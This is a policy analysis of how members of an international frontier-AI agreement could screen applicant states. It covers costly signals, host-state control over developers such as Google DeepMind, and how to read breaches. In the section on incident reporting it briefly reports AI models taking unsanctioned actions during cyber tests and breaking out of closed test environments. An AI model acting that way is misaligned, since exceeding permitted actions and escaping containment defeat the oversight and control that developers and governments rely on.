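# Screening States for AI Agreements When Private Companies Build Frontier AI

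## What membership screening is, and where private developers fit

Membership screening means setting entry conditions for an international agreement so that governments that intend to comply join and those that do not stay out. Existing organizations already do this. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to change their trade rules before they join, and NATO requires them to reform their armed forces and political institutions. A government can easily promise to comply, so a promise is weak evidence of what it intends. Meeting a demanding entry condition is better evidence, because a government that plans to cheat will often decide that the required changes are not worth making.

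States could use the same method for an agreement on advanced AI, such as one that limited how companies train their most capable models or required tests before release. But private companies make many of the decisions such an agreement would cover. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability; American examples include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A host state is a state with legal authority over a developer's headquarters, staff or data centres. Under an ordinary treaty, the host state signs and meets the conditions for joining, but the developer then has to carry out many of the treaty's requirements.

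### The rational design framework

Much of the theory behind screening goes back to *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), in which the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal try to explain why international institutions differ so widely. Membership ranges from a handful of states to nearly all of them, and votes may be equal or weighted by size or contribution. The paper defines an institution broadly, as an explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate and that prescribes, forbids or authorises behaviour, so a treaty with no staff or headquarters counts. The paper also assumes that states build institutions to serve their own goals, so differences in design should follow from differences in the problems states are trying to solve.

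The framework covers five design features: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the institution covers), centralisation (whether a single body carries out important tasks), control (how members take decisions) and flexibility (how the rules adapt to new circumstances). Several problems shape these features. States may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation, they may be tempted to cheat, and there may be many of them, of very unequal weight. They may also face uncertainty, which Koremenos and colleagues divide into three kinds: uncertainty about what others are doing, about the state of the world, and about what others want. With AI, a government might not know whether a rival's data centres are running a prohibited training run, how dangerous the resulting model would be, or whether the rival wants the agreement to hold. Membership rules can help with uncertainty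 about what a rival wants, but not with uncertainty about how dangerous a model is.

The paper combines these parts into sixteen conjectures, each linking one problem to one design feature with everything else held constant. Conjecture M2 matters most for screening: "restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences." The less sure members are of what applicants want, the harder they should make it to join. Conjecture M1 predicts that membership will also be more restrictive where the temptation to cheat is stronger, partly because a small club can reserve its benefits for those who contribute.

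In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) summed up eight case studies and reported that all three studies which addressed M1 contradicted it, while both studies which addressed M2 supported it. Their explanation is that states rarely expel one another from institutions, so the threat of exclusion does little to punish cheats, and that membership mattered more as a source of information and reassurance. M2 is best read as a well-reasoned mechanism that has had little testing, since only two studies support it and one of them is mainly a formal model that its author fitted to a known episode.

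### How an entry price reveals intentions

The mechanism relies on costly signals, which are actions that reveal an actor's intentions because they would be too burdensome for an actor with other intentions. Koremenos and colleagues cite the economist Michael Spence, who applied the idea to education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if a degree takes an able student much less effort than a weak one, employers can use it to tell the two apart, even if the students learned nothing useful from it.

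Entry to an agreement can work the same way. Suppose that membership is worth 10 to any government that joins, but members require reforms first. The reforms reduce that benefit by 6 for a willing government, meaning one that wants the agreement kept, and by 14 for an unwilling government, which has to give up things it hoped to keep. The willing government applies because it gains 4 by joining, while the unwilling government stays away because it would lose 4. Members can then infer a government's intentions from whether it applies, which game theorists call a separating equilibrium.

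Now suppose that the same reforms cost the unwilling government only 8. It gains 2 by joining, so it applies as well, and members learn nothing. If they thought beforehand that an applicant was as likely to be willing as unwilling, they should still think so after it has passed. The reforms may still be worth having for their own sake, but they no longer work as a screen. If the reforms instead cost the willing government 11, nobody joins. Screening therefore requires a condition that costs willing governments less than membership is worth and unwilling governments more, which is impossible if the condition costs every government the same.

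The framework's most fully developed case is NATO's enlargement after the Cold War. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd 2001) examined the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. New members needed firmly established democracy, civilian control of the military, and no ethnic or border disputes with their neighbours. Such terms would be harder for some governments to accept than for others. Settling a border is a large concession for a government that wants its neighbour's territory but a small one for a government that does not.

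Kydd also considered how NATO's membership criteria looked to outsiders. Enlargement built trust among the entrants but weakened it between NATO and Russia. In his model, stricter criteria make expansion less provocative, because an alliance with aggressive aims would be less choosy about whom it admitted. The criteria are therefore also evidence of the existing members' aims. The same could be true of a club of AI powers, whose rivals outside would have reasons to question its purpose.

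Accession to the WTO works similarly, but requires economic reforms instead of military and political ones. Applicants have to bring their main domestic economic rules into line with the organisation's, though certain categories of state sometimes get extra time or special terms. A government that intends to keep protecting its industries gives up more by doing this than one that wanted to open its markets anyway. Staying out of an agreement can also be informative. Koremenos and colleagues regard refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a clear signal to other states, and observe that governments unwilling to accept its terms have generally declined to sign instead of signing and disobeying.

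How demanding the reforms required for entry should be depends partly on how much an entrant would gain by reneging, with a larger gain calling for more demanding reforms. Suppose, in the entry example, that an unwilling government could gain a further 6 by breaking the rules after joining while others kept them. Joining is now worth 16 to it, so reforms that impose a burden of 14 no longer keep it out. If members make the reforms a quarter more demanding for everyone, the burden rises to 17.5 for the unwilling government and 7.5 for the willing one. The unwilling government then stays out again, and the willing one still gains 2.5 by joining.

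Tightening the reforms works only up to a point. Once they are two-thirds more demanding, their burden on the willing government reaches 10, the full value of membership to it. Their burden on the unwilling government is then a little over 23. If cheating from the inside would bring the unwilling government more than about 13 on top of the ordinary value of membership, tightening the same reforms cannot keep it out without also deterring the willing one. Members would have to find a different condition that falls more heavily on governments with bad intentions, or reduce the gain from cheating.

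AI may be close to that limit. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the gains from exploiting such a system might be so large that an aggressive state would make almost any ordinary sacrifice and wait. They also describe a "type shift problem". Standard signalling models treat a state's intentions as fixed, but officials and their aims change, so an honest signal sent this year may be a poor guide to the intentions of the government in power when the temptation arrives. Both points are reasons not to rely on a single test at admission. They matter less where members mainly want to know what an applicant intends over the next few years, and where no one expects a decisive advantage from cheating.

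### Whose intentions the signal reveals

In all of these examples, the government that bears the burden of membership is also the actor whose conduct worries the other members. With frontier AI, these are different actors because private developers build the systems. A signal reveals the intentions of the actor that chooses it and bears its burden, so if the government bears that burden and the developer does not, the other members don't learn the developer's intentions.

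In the entry example, suppose two willing governments each give up 6 for a membership worth 10. One hosts a developer that would respect a limit on training runs, and the other hosts a developer that would look for a way around it. Both governments join because each gains 4. Other members see two identical applications, so they have no reason to revise what they already believed about either company.

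To learn what a developer intends, members need a condition that the developer is free to refuse. If a host state passes a law that forces its developers to open their records, their compliance is not evidence that they want the agreement to succeed, even though they bear the cost. It may show that the law reaches them, which is worth knowing for other reasons. Suppose instead that a developer can refuse inspectors, but its host will be admitted only if it accepts them. Admission is worth 5 to the developer, perhaps through easier access to foreign markets, and accepting inspectors would cost it 2 if it meant to comply and 9 if it did not. It would gain from consenting only if it meant to comply, so its consent would be informative in the way that a government's application is.

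Proposals for costly signals in AI often mix costs to states with costs to private developers. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four types of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* to AI. The table gives one of CSET's examples of each type, and the last column adds who would probably bear the cost.

| Type of signal | When the cost falls | Example in AI | Who would probably pay |
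|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | A government's public statement of AI policy | The government, in reputation |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Licensing and registration requirements | The government in political effort, developers in compliance |
| Instalment costs | In the future, over time | Accounting for AI chips in data centres | Mostly the companies that run the data centres |
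| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover them by later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | The developer that invests |

The problem is clearest with licensing laws. A government that pushes a licensing law through its legislature against opposition shows that it cares about oversight, but the companies that then apply for licences show only that they want to stay in business. CSET itself warns that AI companies may have different motives from the state where they are headquartered, and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

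Patell and Guest address the objection that companies, rather than the US government, are driving the development of powerful AI. They reply that the government may buy the most strategic systems from the companies and may become more closely entwined with them. It has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that rivals may assume close links even where few exist, citing research that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power even though a private firm had built it.

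That reply works reasonably well for Patell and Guest's question, since only a government could threaten another country's survival. It works poorly for an agreement on how developers train and test their models, because a company can breach it on its own. The AlphaGo episode may also point to another danger. Members who see a firm as an arm of its state could mistake a sincere government's signal for a guarantee of the firm's behaviour.

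### What the framework offers on companies

The framework treats states as the key actors, but Koremenos and colleagues say in a note that most of their analysis extends to nonstate actors. They also observe that counting firms increases the number of actors. In their example, sulphur pollution from factories in the American Midwest involves two actors if only the United States and Canada count, but many more if each factory owner does. They conjecture that larger numbers call for more centralisation, leave each member with less control, and make flexible rules harder to run.

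They treat the number of actors as a fact about the problem and membership as a choice the designers make. A developer whose decisions could wreck an agreement is therefore a relevant actor whether or not anyone invites it to sign.

The original case studies contain less about firms. In two of the eight, on air travel and on commercial arbitration, companies take part in international bargaining in their own right. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that both studies leave out how firms lobby their governments, and that relationship is central for AI. The closest parallel may be James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, one of the two that supported M2. Ratifying such a treaty imposes burdens on a state and so signals its intentions, but soldiers on the battlefield decide whether prisoners live. A host government may have much less control over a private developer than an army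 has over its soldiers, because an army can order soldiers to obey and court-martial those who refuse.

Judging an applicant therefore means asking whether its government is both willing and able to make the developers it hosts keep the agreement. A government that is willing but not able may end up in involuntary defection, breaching the agreement because it cannot deliver what it promised rather than because it chose to cheat. A control test checks whether a government can direct its private firms in practice, beyond having the necessary laws.

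States can also choose how closely an international body deals with the companies. Under jurisdictional certification, the body certifies a state's oversight of its AI companies, but not the companies themselves. Under sponsorship, a state vouches for a private firm to the body and must supervise that firm. Under direct vetting, the body checks a developer directly without making it a member. Under direct admission, a developer signs an agreement or joins an institution in its own name.

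## Finding out who decides what frontier AI does in each state

Members judging an applicant first need to know who makes the decisions the agreement would cover. Developers make many of them, but a parent company or the owner of a data centre may be able to block them. An assessor can list each decision, who can make it, and who else can block it.

### The decisions to map

An agreement on frontier AI would probably cover six decisions. A developer decides whether to start a large training run, whether to use the finished model internally, whether to release it to customers, and whether to publish its weights, which are the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. It also decides how to secure the model and whether to report incidents.

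The decision to train usually lies with the developer. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that the choice was their own. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A cloud company that refused to supply the computers could stop a training run, or at least delay it until the developer found another supplier.

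Outsiders will find it harder to stop internal use, because they may not know about it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An agreement that set conditions only on release would not have covered Model 2.

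A model's release can be partial, so the map should also record who sets the terms of release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments sometimes take part in these decisions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that American investors and executives asked for clear rules instead of ad hoc government decisions about access.

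Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer cannot undo it, so anyone with the power to stop publication has to use it beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers who publish weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Securing a model means protecting its weights from theft and keeping it contained during tests. If the developer rents its computers, the data centre's owner controls part of that security. A developer can break an incident-reporting rule by doing nothing, so the assessor has to ask who else would find out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights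 AI scaling risks* (2026). But when models at Anthropic and Meta broke out of closed test environments inside the companies, the companies reported it themselves, and a government with no inspectors there would have had to rely on their word.

### Why one developer can have several host states

A developer's headquarters, parent company, staff and data centres may all be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the parts of the AI supply chain that a country's companies provide from the parts located on its territory. The two can differ widely. Swiss companies provide nine of the parts they track, but only one of them is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies provide one, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show government control.

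Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland, according to Surf Wiki's *Google DeepMind*, and it belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Six governments therefore have authority over some part of DeepMind.

Its British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, works more like a research contractor than an independent developer. All of its £1,325 million turnover in 2024 came from research and development for other Alphabet companies, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. Other Alphabet companies also employ its workforce, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

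The British company also used only 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 840 kilowatts. By comparison, OpenAI's computers had a capacity of about 600,000 kilowatts at the end of 2024. The machines that train Google DeepMind's models must therefore belong to another part of the group, whichever country they are in.

Data centres can add further host states, since American cloud companies fairly often build them abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Suppose an American developer trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf. The local government could stop the run by closing the site or cutting off its power, but it could not prevent the developer from resuming the run in another country from a saved copy. It would also have little say over when managers in California released the finished model. The US government has authority over those managers, but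 it might need the Gulf government's permission to inspect the building. If only one of the two governments joined the agreement, the members would lack the other's authority over the developer or the data centre.

### Where the developers and the computers are

Only the United States and China clearly host frontier developers whose headquarters and parent companies are both on their territory. In Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which runs to August 2026, those two countries account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute (the computing power used to train these models). The Chinese developers are somewhat behind. The best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has cyber skills that the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

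Britain is a third host state if having a developer's headquarters is enough to qualify. Statistics often don't show this. For example, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts Google DeepMind among the largest US-based developers.

Counts of models show a similar concentration. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. These counts are upper limits on the number of frontier models, because a model can be notable for its historical significance or citations without being near the frontier. Companies built 87 of that year's 95 notable models and universities built one, so an assessor can expect companies to make most of the decisions on the map.

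Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns most of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
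| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Probably Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. So a state can have a great deal of computing power on its territory without hosting a frontier developer, and a company that is not a frontier developer today could rent enough computing power to become one.

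Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

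For most applicants, the map will have few entries, perhaps some data centres owned by foreign companies and a research office. The few states with authority over a developer's headquarters or parent company will be harder to screen. An agreement without the United States or China would miss most of the decisions it was meant to govern.

### Why the map has gaps and goes out of date

The most serious gap is in what governments know about unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

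A government that knows only about released models could vouch for a developer in good faith without knowing about its most capable systems. Asking the developer once would not be enough either. In August 2026, Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than the step to its Mythos model earlier that year. A government that relied on that description might have badly underestimated what Anthropic had by November. Even for released models, Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training duration for several of their largest systems.

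The location of computers is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes computers abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which Epoch AI says US export rules generally permit. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a country that the map shows only as hosting someone else's data centre.

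Even an accurate map would soon be out of date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If growth has been steady, about three-quarters of all the computing power ever sold is less than eighteen months old. Relationships between companies also change quickly. SpaceX bought xAI and now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, so the map could list it as both a developer and a supplier to its rivals. Assessors would need to redo the map regularly, and whenever a developer changed its owner or main supplier.

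### A worked map: the United Kingdom

Suppose Britain applies to join an agreement that covers all six decisions. A full map would include every developer with staff or data centres in the country, but Google DeepMind is the most important case. Suppose also that British ministers have complete legal authority over every person, company and computer on British soil. This assumption is generous, but it separates the limits of geography from the limits of current law.

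| Decision | Who probably decides | What Britain could do | Could Britain stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Google and Google DeepMind managers | Forbid staff and data centres in Britain to take part | **No** |
| Use a model internally | The same managers | Forbid its use in British offices | Only in Britain |
| Release a model | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Keep the model off the British market | **No**, outside Britain |
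| Publish a model's weights | Google and Google DeepMind managers | Forbid staff in Britain to publish them | **No** |
| Secure a model | Google, including its data centre staff | Set and inspect standards at British sites | It could stop poor security only in Britain |
| Report incidents | Google and Google DeepMind managers | Require reports from companies and staff in Britain | It could stop concealment only of what they know |

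The entry for release comes from Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which names the forum as the body that approves new models. If its members work in London, ministers could order them to withhold approval, but Alphabet could then give the decision to managers in California. It could also move a training run abroad, using Google's computers and researchers in other countries. An order from London would come too late if anyone in the group had already published the model's weights.

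Britain would still have some influence because Google might need months to replace the work of its London researchers. The British company's accounts list failure to attract and retain talent as a risk to the group's AI work. Ministers could use this reliance on London staff to delay a project or bargain over it. However, the parent company could accept the delay, so other members should not treat this influence as a power to stop the project.

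So far Britain has had more access to Google's models than control over them. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3, but says its own forum approves releases. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that after Google released an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without key safety information, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a public commitment. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked for a frontier AI standards body inside the US government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

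Britain could therefore make credible promises about what happens in its own offices and data centres, and about sharing what its institute learns from testing. It could not promise that Google DeepMind would refrain from a prohibited training run or release. Members would need that commitment from the United States, the state with authority over Alphabet.

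## Telling an unwilling government from one that cannot deliver

As Google DeepMind's case shows, British ministers might want an agreement to succeed but be unable to make a developer comply. Another government might have full control over its developers but not want to enforce the agreement. The resulting breaches can look the same from abroad, but members need to tell them apart because a government that cannot comply may need help, while one that chose to cheat needs an incentive to stop.

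### Four types of government

A government may be willing or unwilling to keep the agreement, and able or unable to make its developers keep it, which gives four types.

| Type of government | What its developers probably do | What a breach probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Comply, apart from accidents and concealment | A rare failure of supervision |
| Willing but unable | Decide largely for themselves | Involuntary defection |
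| Unwilling but able | Break the rules when the government wants them to | Deliberate cheating |
| Unwilling and unable | Decide largely for themselves | The developer's own choice, which the government may welcome |

An unwilling government does more damage if it can influence its developers. It can press a cautious developer to start a prohibited training run, or promise to protect one that does. If it has little influence, it can do little to make developers either violate the agreement or comply with it, and a developer with its own reasons to comply may still do so.

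A government can belong to different types for different decisions. Britain, for example, is better able to enforce security rules than to stop a release. A government might also support incident reporting but oppose any limit on training. An assessor therefore has to judge willingness and ability separately for each decision on the map.

Willingness is also harder to judge than the table suggests, because governments are rarely united. Putnam (1988) argues in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that "the state" should be a plural noun, since the officials at its centre disagree on nearly all important issues. Calling a government willing therefore means predicting that the officials who want the agreement will keep winning those arguments.

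### Promises that depend on someone else

Putnam describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Leaders reach a tentative agreement at the international table, and people at the domestic table must then ratify it. Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, so it can fail without a vote. For example, it fails if a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate. By that definition, a developer that refuses to observe an agreed limit on training has refused to ratify the agreement.

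Putnam calls a breach involuntary defection when it results from failed ratification, and voluntary defection when a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so and nobody can enforce the agreement. The risk of involuntary defection depends on the government's win-set, Putnam's term for all the agreements that would gain enough support at home, so a government with a small win-set can safely make few promises.

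If negotiators knew exactly what people at home would accept, they would never propose an agreement that would fail. Involuntary defection therefore depends on uncertainty about domestic politics, as Putnam acknowledges in a note. The political scientist Keisuke Iida studied this uncertainty formally in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) and found that ratification is not guaranteed when information about domestic politics is incomplete. Negotiators under domestic constraints may nevertheless expect to do better than those without them, so a government may have good reason to make a promise it might be unable to keep.

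Governments are likely to face this kind of uncertainty with AI. A minister may not know which limits a developer would accept, or whether the developer would move work abroad to avoid them. Asking the developer beforehand would help only partly, because it could exaggerate its objections to get easier terms.

Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and President Carter promised to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted, and the agreement had no safeguards to stop him from keeping the benefits and dropping his promise. The negotiators worried much less about that than about whether he could overcome opposition at home. The Americans tried to persuade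 the others that Carter faced severe constraints on energy policy but could deliver the limited commitments he was offering. In the end, the governments kept almost every promise.

Putnam cites other promises that governments failed to keep. The US Congress refused to approve a change in customs valuation that American negotiators had accepted in trade talks, and a Japanese prime minister failed to deliver on a promise to President Nixon about textiles. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the American budget deficit, however much the president wanted to.

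One member's inability to comply can also harm cooperation between the others. In explaining conjecture M1, which links restrictive membership to the temptation to cheat, Koremenos and colleagues warn that wide membership may be a mistake when a state may be unable to comply. They cite the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, who argue that if the only way to punish one state in a three-state agreement for a breach is to suspend the agreement, the other two must also stop cooperating with each other.

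Suppose two states each comply in 95% of years, independently of one another, so both comply in about 90% of years. If they admit a third state that complies in only half of all years, all three comply in about 45%. If members suspend the agreement after every breach, admitting the third state raises suspensions from about one year in ten to more than half of all years, even if that state intends to comply. Members could avoid this by finding a punishment that affects only the state in breach, or by excluding the third state.

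### Why screening for willingness is not enough

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much screening for willingness can achieve by itself. Suppose that 60% of applicant governments are willing, 50% are able, and willingness and ability are independent. Developers comply with probability 0.95 if their government is willing and able, and 0.2 if it is unwilling and able. If it is unable, they comply with probability 0.5 whether or not it is willing.

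Members first set an entry test that serves as a costly signal. Every willing government passes, and so do 10% of the unwilling ones. Members then add a control test, which every able government and 20% of the unable ones pass. The table uses 1,000 imaginary applicants so that the results are whole numbers.

| | All applicants | After the entry test | After both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 300 | 300 | 300 |
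| Willing but unable | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Unwilling but able | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Unwilling and unable | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **640** | **384** |
| Share willing | 60% | 94% | 94% |
| Share able | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Expected compliance | 57.5% | 70% | 84% |

The entry test is a very good test of intentions, raising members' confidence that a government is willing from 60% to about 94%. But expected compliance rises only from 57.5% to about 70%, because nearly half of the governments admitted are willing ones whose developers comply half the time. Even a perfect entry test, which kept out every unwilling government, would raise expected compliance only to 72.5%.

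Members could not rely on the control test alone either. It would admit all 200 unwilling but able governments, whose developers are the least likely to comply, and so would leave expected compliance at 62.5%, lower than under the entry test. A government's control over its developers is reassuring only if the other members have reason to trust how it will use that control.

Using both tests raises expected compliance to about 84%, but it also excludes 240 of the 300 willing but unable governments. The example assumes these governments cannot direct their developers, so excluding them would not change what the developers do. It would stop other members from relying on promises that are no more likely to be kept than broken. However, members would also lose any information those governments could have shared and any chance to help them gain control of their developers.

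The results depend heavily on the assumption that willingness and ability are unrelated. A government that wants an agreement may already have spent years building up the powers to enforce one. Suppose that 80% of willing governments were able, while the overall share of able governments stayed at 50%. The entry test alone would then raise expected compliance to about 84%, because a government that showed it was willing would probably be able too. Willing governments could also be less likely to be able, if the governments with the most control over their developers were the most tempted to use those developers to gain an advantage over rivals. Members should therefore look for evidence of how willingness and ability are related among actual applicants before deciding how much a control test would add.

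### What a breach reveals about a government

No screen is perfect, so members will sometimes have to interpret a breach by a government they have admitted. Research on peace talks offers a useful model. *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd (who also wrote the study of NATO enlargement) and Barbara Walter, uses game theory to explain why extremists can wreck some peace processes but not others. In its model, moderates on two sides are trying to make peace but do not fully trust each other, and extremists on one side attack the other to increase that mistrust. The model predicts that the extremists are most likely to succeed when the side under attack believes the other side's moderates are strong.

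An extremist attack can damage trust in moderates more when they are thought to be strong, even though strong moderates should make better partners. Kydd and Walter explain in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that the side under attack cannot easily see how hard the moderates are trying to suppress extremists, so it has to judge mainly by whether attacks happen. If it thinks the moderates are weak, an attack reveals little about what they want, because they could not have prevented it. If it thinks they are strong, it has to consider that they could have prevented the attack and chose not to.

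Kydd and Walter's main case is the Israeli–Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. Israelis often asked whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat was unable or unwilling to stop attacks. Arafat's election victory in 1996 showed that he was popular and powerful, and Kydd and Walter argue that attacks therefore damaged Israeli trust more afterwards. The case fits the model, but many other things affected Israeli opinion in those years, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

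The same reasoning applies when a developer breaks an AI agreement. Take the 640 governments admitted after the entry test, about 6% of which are unwilling. Of the 320 that are able, 300 are willing and 20 are unwilling. A developer will break the rules under about 15 of the willing governments (5% of 300) and 16 of the unwilling ones (80% of 20). So if members know that a government is able and its developer commits a breach, the chance that the government is unwilling rises from about 6% to 52% (16 in 31).

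The 320 unable governments also include 300 willing and 20 unwilling ones. Half of each group will have a breach, which is 150 willing governments and 10 unwilling ones. The chance that a government with a breach is unwilling is therefore 10 in 160, or about 6%, the same as before the breach. Members learn nothing about its intentions from the breach, because its developers would have behaved the same way whatever it wanted.

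Often members will not know whether the government was able to deliver, so they will have to combine the two groups. Breaches will occur under 191 of the 640 governments, and 26 of those 191 are unwilling, so the chance of unwillingness rises to about 14%, well below 52%. The same breach could therefore justify a severe or a mild response, depending on what members can find out about the government's control over its developers.

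If breaches happen independently, a second one would raise the chance that an able government is unwilling from 52% to about 94%. The chance that an unable government is also unwilling would stay at 6%, even after ten breaches.

However, members can trust one government's intentions more than another's and still expect less compliance from its developers. After one breach, expected compliance under an able government falls from about 90% to 56%, which is still slightly higher than the 50% that members should expect under an unable government that has kept its reputation for good faith. Putnam observes that involuntary defection can harm cooperation as much as voluntary defection. If the breach is a training run that produces a dangerous model, the model is just as dangerous when the host government meant to comply.

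AI developers differ from the extremists in Kydd and Walter's model because they would usually break a rule for commercial reasons, not to destroy the agreement. But a developer that wanted the agreement to collapse could use the extremists' strategy. Its breach would damage trust most if other members believed that its government had firm control over the developer. If those members then stopped cooperating with the government, the developer would get what it wanted.

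For peace processes, Kydd and Walter recommend that third parties monitor how each side carries out the agreement, which reduces the need to guess from attacks alone. Under an AI agreement, monitors could look at what the government did before and after a breach. For example, they could check whether it had inspected the developer, when it learned of the prohibited work, and whether it tried to stop that work. Koremenos and colleagues similarly say that central bodies can help states judge whether a breach was deliberate or had an excuse.

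### Why a government might feign weakness

An unwilling but able government has a strong reason to look weak. If it persuades other members that it could not have stopped its developer, they will still put the chance that it is unwilling at 6%, rather than raising it to 52%, so it can cheat and keep most of its reputation. Putnam warns that a negotiator might misrepresent a voluntary defection as involuntary, and that other governments and outside analysts may find it hard to tell the difference.

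Looking weak hurts a government, because other governments prefer to make deals with someone who can deliver. Putnam gives the example of Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator whose ability to win support at home made his promises abroad more credible. Putnam leaves open how far a reputation carries over between a negotiator and a whole government. A new administration might be able to blame its predecessor for a broken agreement and start again.

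Weakness at home can also help a government in negotiations. If it could get only a narrow range of agreements approved domestically (a small "win-set"), it can say that it would like to accept a proposal but could never get it approved. During talks on the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A host government negotiating over AI could claim that its developers would leave the country if the limits were too strict. Sometimes the claim would be true, and the government would have no reason to correct anyone who overestimated the risk of developers leaving.

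At the Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the extra spending that other governments were demanding, but expected great difficulty getting it past opponents at home. He acted reluctant in public and let foreign leaders appear to force the decision, and only his closest advisers suspected otherwise. The pretence helped the agreement. But if outsiders could not tell what a chancellor wanted in a well-documented negotiation between allies, they may find it much harder to judge a rival government that blames a secretive company.

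A government can also use private companies to do what it has promised not to do itself. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Nixon administration responded to pressure from American steel producers. International trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which private Japanese companies "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. The companies might well have expected an official quota if they had refused. Similarly, a government could informally tell a developer that it would welcome a prohibited training run, and later describe the run as a private decision.

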